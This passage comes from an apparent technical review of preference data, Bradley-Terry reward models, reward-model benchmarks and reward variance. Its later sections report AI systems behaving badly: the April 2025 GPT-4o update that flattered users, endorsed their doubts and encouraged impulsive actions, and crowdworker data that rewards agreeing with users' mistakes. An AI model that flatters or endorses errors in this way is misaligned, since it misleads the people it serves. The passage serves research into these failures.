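Zhang and colleagues read samples of the pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators disagreed, and identified causes for the disagreements, often more than one per pair. They attributed more than 75% of the disagreements to factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt.

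| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement is not simple noise. But they inferred the reasons for it from the texts, and each annotator had judged each pair only once. A visible difference in length doesn't show that an annotator who preferred the shorter response would prefer it again a week later.

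Evidence from repeated judgements is less favourable to that conclusion. In the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated 21 language models. The dataset identifies each rater, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, could look for people who had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of 683 such cases (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

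They then classified the 44 inconsistent cases in which the text was identical. They saw no basis for any preference in 57% of these cases, and in 32% they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot. Only one case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent ratings, and people may be more consistent when they compare responses than when they score them.

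Inconsistent raters may also bias the average rating. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings could come from the scale itself, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

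Differences between groups are another possible source of systematic disagreement. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. Chance could produce a figure this large. If every judge in both groups had an 80% chance of choosing the same response, the groups would still name opposite winners on 11% of the pairs where each was unanimous. Jha also found that the two experts on a pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, counting ties, so disagreement within a group was common.

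*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) cannot settle the question, because only one person rated each conversation, but it does compare preferences for whole models. In its representative US sample, people gave the most popular model the top rating only 45% of the time when they saw it beside up to three others. Rankings also changed with the raters' region, and one model rose seven places among participants in Africa. But rankings from random samples of 100 people varied considerably too, so not every regional difference reflects values.

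In a larger survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses, three of which researchers had selected to express different values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that people's choices varied widely within every country, for example between traditional and secular answers. Some of this variation must be chance, because each person's position on a scale from 0 to 1 is based on about seven choices. If people chose at random, their positions would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15.

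The same study found that ordinary preference data can hide differences in values. The 21 language models it tested nearly always gave secular, individualist answers in English, and four samples from one model often included no alternative. People who want a religious answer cannot express that preference by choosing between two secular ones. The researchers also tried asking a model for four responses with diverse values. With GPT-4o as the judge, training on the resulting comparisons raised win rates for the intended values from near 50% to between 70% and 90%.

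These studies do not agree on how much disagreement is systematic. They define systematic disagreement differently, and none of them had many people each judge the same pairs of responses several times.

### Tests of transitivity

Finding a cycle of preferences requires at least three responses to the same prompt and a judgement of every pair. Most datasets have only two responses per prompt, and a ranking by one person cannot contain a cycle. Few studies have therefore tested people's judgements of text directly for cycles, and most published figures come from language models acting as judges.

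*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three models on long answers to questions and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a rate of 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of all triples, or in 50% of those where the first two choices form a chain (A over B, then B over C).

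These rates do not refute the Bradley-Terry model, which also predicts some cycles when choices are partly random. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The model then requires 84.5% for A over C, and the chance of a cycle is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845 = 15.2%.

The two terms, one for each direction of the cycle, are equal under the Bradley-Terry model, so a better test would repeat the judgements and check whether one direction is more common than the other.

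Other features of model judges add cycles unrelated to quality. The three models that Jha tested reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two responses changed places. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied 20 models' choices among questions from Quora and found that more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Models that strongly favoured one position had more cycles, and the correlation was −0.60 when they were excluded.

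Pooling can produce cycles even when all the answers come from one model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats a model's answers as a mixture of several consistent rankings, which has the same effect as pooling answers from people with different tastes.

Zhang and colleagues built the cyclic preferences tested in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* by changing the criterion from pair to pair, so that A might beat B on honesty and B might beat C on helpfulness. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how common cycles are, and do not show that judges using one criterion produce them.

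### Tests of the logistic curve

Few studies have directly tested the logistic form on text. The clearest early test is in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic's researchers grouped held-out pairs by their fitted reward gap Δ and checked how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response. For reward models trained on helpfulness alone, that share closely followed the predicted 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). For those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, people chose the higher-scoring response slightly more often than predicted.

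This match between predicted and observed shares supports using the scores as probabilities, at least for responses like those in the data. It is weaker evidence about how judges choose, because the preference loss itself pushes a network's average predictions toward the observed shares, and predictions can match on average across a group of pairs while being wrong for individual pairs. Anthropic had also dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences, so the test left out many close comparisons.

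Other reward models fit less well. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) took preference probabilities from two open reward models and found that they matched the recorded choices better after recalibration, which replaces each predicted probability with the observed share of choices among pairs with similar predictions. In the study of divided pairs, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels from MultiPref. On average, these models gave the higher-scoring response a 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed and 66% when most annotators had called the pair a tie. Their predictions for divided pairs were much like those for agreed pairs. Training on every individual label reduced the averages to 67% and 58%, but did not enable the models to identify pairs on which annotators disagreed.

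Majority voting makes such overconfidence likely. If each judge prefers A with probability 70%, a majority of three judges prefers A with probability 78%, and the fitted gap rises from 0.85 to 1.29.

A decisive test would need many judgements of every pair among three or more responses. The dataset that accompanies the five-country survey comes closer than most, with 233,319 comparisons and at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts. But its annotators chose the best of four responses, and Luce's rule can fit any four shares of those choices exactly. Testing the rule would require showing people smaller sets of the same responses as well.

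### Length, style, confidence and agreement

Labellers often rate longer responses higher. In the summarisation project, they rated the first three sentences of news articles at 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written highlights at 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and a regression estimated that length accounted for about 0.55 of the 0.69-point difference. This isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. When the researchers read 20 of the most lopsided judgements, they found that 13 of the highlights left out a key point.

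Length was the most common cause of disagreement between annotators in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Some annotators may therefore strongly prefer longer responses and others shorter ones, even when the average preference for longer responses is small.

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that ratings rose with length, numbered lists and a closing question, and fell with line breaks, refusals and phrases such as "As an AI". These features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings. However, the models had instructions to write at most 50 words, which limited the effect length could have.

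People also reward confident answers that they have not checked. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Similarly, Anthropic's reward model was right 86% of the time on a separate test, but in each of its three most confident errors it scored a polished, misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the higher-scoring answer gave wrong numbers for the US Electoral College. That answer was written by people, and the reward model was trained only on text written by language models, so a lack of similar training data may have contributed to the error.

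*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) studied agreement with the user by collecting 1,330 human comparisons on 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, chose between a truthful correction of the user's mistake and a response that endorsed it. They sometimes preferred the endorsement, and accuracy varied from worker to worker. A reward model fitted to such choices learns to give some reward for agreeing with the user.

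### From the labels to the policy

A small bias in the labels can become a large one in the policy. Suppose judges choose a response with a list over an equally good one without a list 55% of the time. The fitted reward gap is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of writing a list by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. If the reference policy writes lists 8% of the time, the best policy writes them 39% of the time.

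The reward model can also add a bias that the labels lack. In the chatbot answers that Eisenstein and colleagues studied, the reward model favored lists, although an audit of the labels would have found almost no preference for them.

Studies of annotators therefore can't show how much each departure from the Bradley-Terry model harms the trained policy. Measuring that would require policies trained on datasets that differ only in the departure. The nearest evidence comes from removing suspect labels. In the summarisation project, most attempts to filter the data made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the workers who agreed least with others did not help. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

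## Benchmarks and reports from reward models in use

Training a policy is expensive, so developers usually test a reward model by itself first. The standard measure is accuracy on held-out pairs, where random guessing gives 50%. A harder test puts one good response among several bad ones and counts a success only if the model scores the good one highest. With four responses, random guessing gives 25%.

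Luce's rule gives a rough conversion between accuracy on pairs and accuracy on sets of four responses. If a good response has three times the strength of each bad one, it beats a single bad one 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of the time. Against three bad ones, it comes first 3/(3 + 3), or 50%, of the time. Similarly, 90% on pairs corresponds to 75% on sets of four.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them in the four-response format. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased ones from people's conversations with chatbots, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. The table lists the six domains and the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters that had the highest average in the paper.

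| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad responses | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | Wrong answers | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | They comply or refuse when they should not | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | They drift off the question | 98.4% |
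| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | 81.2% |

The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of its score depends on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. It is the only domain where the size of reward gaps affects the score.

The overall score, 84.1% for Skywork-Reward-V2, is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Some domains are so small that this average has a standard error of about one point, so a difference of that size between leading models is weak evidence that one is better.

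Malik and colleagues also trained many reward models of their own and found that a second pass through the data sometimes helped, contrary to the usual advice. In one series, the score rose from 60.0% after one pass to 63.5% after two, then fell to 61.9% after three. At a higher learning rate, every extra pass lowered it.

### RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, tested whether reward models score content or style. For about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety, they produced a right and a wrong response. GPT-4o wrote both in most cases, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising the stronger writer. Each response has a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

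- In the easy comparisons, the right response has the more elaborate style.
- In the normal ones, both have the same style.
- In the hard ones, the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that always favoured the more elaborate response would score 100% when the correct response was the more elaborate one, 50% when the styles matched and it had to guess, and 0% on hard comparisons, where the correct response was plainer. Its average would be 50%, the same as guessing. Many reward models in 2024 tended to favour elaborate responses. The one with the best average, an earlier Skywork model, scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6% on the three kinds of comparison, and only 28.4% on hard comparisons in maths.

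In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Changing one word so that the text wrongly named quantum entanglement lowered the score to 4.47, and a longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66.

Some newer models do much better on the hard comparisons. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen scored 91.9%, 85.7% and 70.1%. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained for the same paper on Skywork's older public dataset scored only 42.4% on the hard comparisons, so being newer does not by itself remove the bias.

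*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives scores on both benchmarks as of June 2026. In the paper's own system, a language model follows a written judging procedure and can consult rubrics, checklists and tools.

| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM, using Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0% | 91.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion, built on Llama | 84.1% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B as an ordinary judge | 81.1% | 89.8% |
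| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion, built on Qwen | 78.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o as an ordinary judge | 64.9% | 73.1% |

A small reward model that outputs one number therefore still matches a much larger judge on these tests. It does far worse on IF-RewardBench, which measures how well a scorer ranks responses to detailed instructions. There the Llama-based Skywork model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.13 with the correct ones, compared with 0.41 for Qwen3.5-27B as an ordinary judge and 0.52 for Skill-RM. This weakness was already visible in the precise-instructions domain of RewardBench 2, though not in the high overall average.

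DPO's implicit rewards were 2.0 to 5.3 points more accurate on RM-Bench than separate reward models trained on the same four datasets.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 largely predicts how well it works for best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select from 16 responses to each question in a set drawn from seven standard tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. They generated the responses with a fairly weak language model because stronger ones answered too many questions correctly for the selection to matter much.

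The results for reinforcement learning are very different. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy was a version of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, that had only been trained to imitate example answers. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
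| The same, but with reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The correlation between the benchmark score and the policy's score is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three that learned from reversed preferences. The benchmark can detect a broken reward model, but among the nine in the first row, a 19-point difference in accuracy had almost no effect on the policy. The reward model with the highest accuracy, built on Llama Instruct, barely improved the policy, although it was the best of the 17 at choosing among finished responses.

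Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own starting model, instead of using the trained model itself. The lower results with other prompts fit the earlier theory about coverage. The larger drop with Llama Instruct is harder to explain, since Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct come from the same base model.

DPO on the same preference data brought the policy to 60.3, while the best PPO run reached 60.7. The PPO figure is the best of several settings and checkpoints, so the 0.4 difference is not evidence that either method is better.

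It is also uncertain how well scores on other benchmarks predict the performance of trained policies. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and PPO results, compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench. But the p-value of 0.07 for the RM-Bench correlation implies only about 12 data points, from four reward models on three kinds of task, which gives a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.85. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the first RewardBench and RLHF results among top reward models. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites a weak correlation for pairwise accuracy on RMB, a benchmark covering 49 kinds of real use.

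### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but a policy learns from the differences between them. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the rewards over responses that the policy itself writes:

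Var[r(x, y)] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²],

where y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy to the same prompt.

The simplest case is a policy that can set each response's probability separately. It gives each response an adjustable number, its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the logit of y is

π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − average reward).

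Suppose a policy writes responses A and B half the time each. Two reward models rank the responses correctly, but one scores A higher by 1 and the other by 0.01. The slope of expected reward with respect to A's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.25, with the first model and 0.0025 with the second. Without a KL penalty, the policy needs 100 times as much training with the second model to raise A's probability to 90%.

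Multiplying every reward by 100 would solve the problem in this example, but it would not help if the reward model already gave very different scores to responses that the policy almost never writes and nearly equal scores to the ones it does write. Razin and colleagues therefore put all rewards on a common scale before comparing their variance. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The theory that compares the two routes assumes exact optimisation, so it does not cover this problem.

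They tested the idea on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by narrowing the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows three of the five, the sixth and the true reward.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
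|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Although the squeezed reward was perfectly accurate, the true reward rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the fitted reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the squeezed one partly explains the negative signs because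 it was designed to combine perfect accuracy with very low variance.

High variance does not make up for low accuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward, but its low accuracy kept the true reward from rising as much. Which of the four worked best depended on the starting policy. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because the gains from an inaccurate reward model level off sooner and can reverse.

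Low variance in the rewards does not harm best-of-n selection, which uses only their order. This is consistent with the strong correlation Malik and colleagues found for best-of-n.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure in a deployed system came from an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

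OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), said that the company trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

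OpenAI partly blames the new reward signal. Its early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that the changes may have contributed to sycophancy in combination. Together, they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

This can happen without a change in either signal. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below an honest one, and user feedback scores it 0.5 above.

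| Weight of primary signal | Weight of user feedback | Combined gap for flattery | Change in the odds of flattery, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.14 | 0.25 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.10 | 2.7 times |

OpenAI has not disclosed its actual weights or how it fits each signal. A thumbs-up rates one response rather than comparing two, so the standard Bradley-Terry fit does not apply to it directly. The case therefore provides little evidence about errors in that formula. It provides better evidence about the labels, and is consistent with the experiments in which crowdworkers sometimes preferred a response that endorsed their mistake.

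OpenAI also did not publish results from a training run with the feedback signal removed and everything else unchanged, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal, the weighting or the other changes.

OpenAI's checks also failed. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These are similar to the feedback the update had learned from, so they were likely to share its bias, just as a gold model can share errors with the reward models it is meant to check.

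### Goblins

A later case is less serious, but OpenAI traced its cause more closely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models began often using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers.

The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, making them about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

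OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour first spread through shared training, then grew stronger because some of the model's outputs became examples for later imitation training. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5.

This is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o case that a reward signal favoured the behaviour, because it comes from comparing answers to the same task. The evidence about how the habit spread is weaker, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data at the same time. OpenAI also does not say whether the signal came from a fitted reward model, a written rubric or a model acting as a judge.

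### What developers use now

Some reinforcement learning now checks answers directly instead of scoring them with a learned reward model. Lambert credits Tulu 3 with introducing this method to general assistants and DeepSeek's R1 with scaling it up for reasoning. He describes preference training as now largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

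Developers still need some model of quality when there is no answer to check. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that "general-domain alignment has no such oracle". It names two dominant kinds of reward model, those fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss and those that write out a judgement as text. Its alternative predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, but still uses a Bradley-Terry loss when learning from comparisons.

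Direct training, as in DPO, also remains in use, often as one stage among several. Tulu 3 was trained by imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. In tests by Chen and colleagues, its average on three measures of instruction following was 37.0% after imitation, 43.6% after DPO and 45.1% after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came with DPO, though the order of the stages may have affected how much reinforcement learning could add.

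Judges that write out their reasoning are becoming more common for subjective tasks. Chen and colleagues cite the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2, which critiques its own responses. They object that single-number reward models "compress complex, resource-grounded evidence into opaque scores". They say a written procedure lets developers see which criterion a response failed. When they used Skill-RM as the reward for reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 45.9% on the same three measures, compared with 44.7% for a similar method without Skill-RM. The gain is small, and each judgement takes more computation than a single score.

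These accounts do not show how many developers still fit Bradley-Terry reward models for their main products. In its reports, OpenAI confirms that it used several learned or designed reward signals at once in 2025 and 2026, but does not disclose whether any of them comes from pairwise comparisons or whether it also uses direct training.
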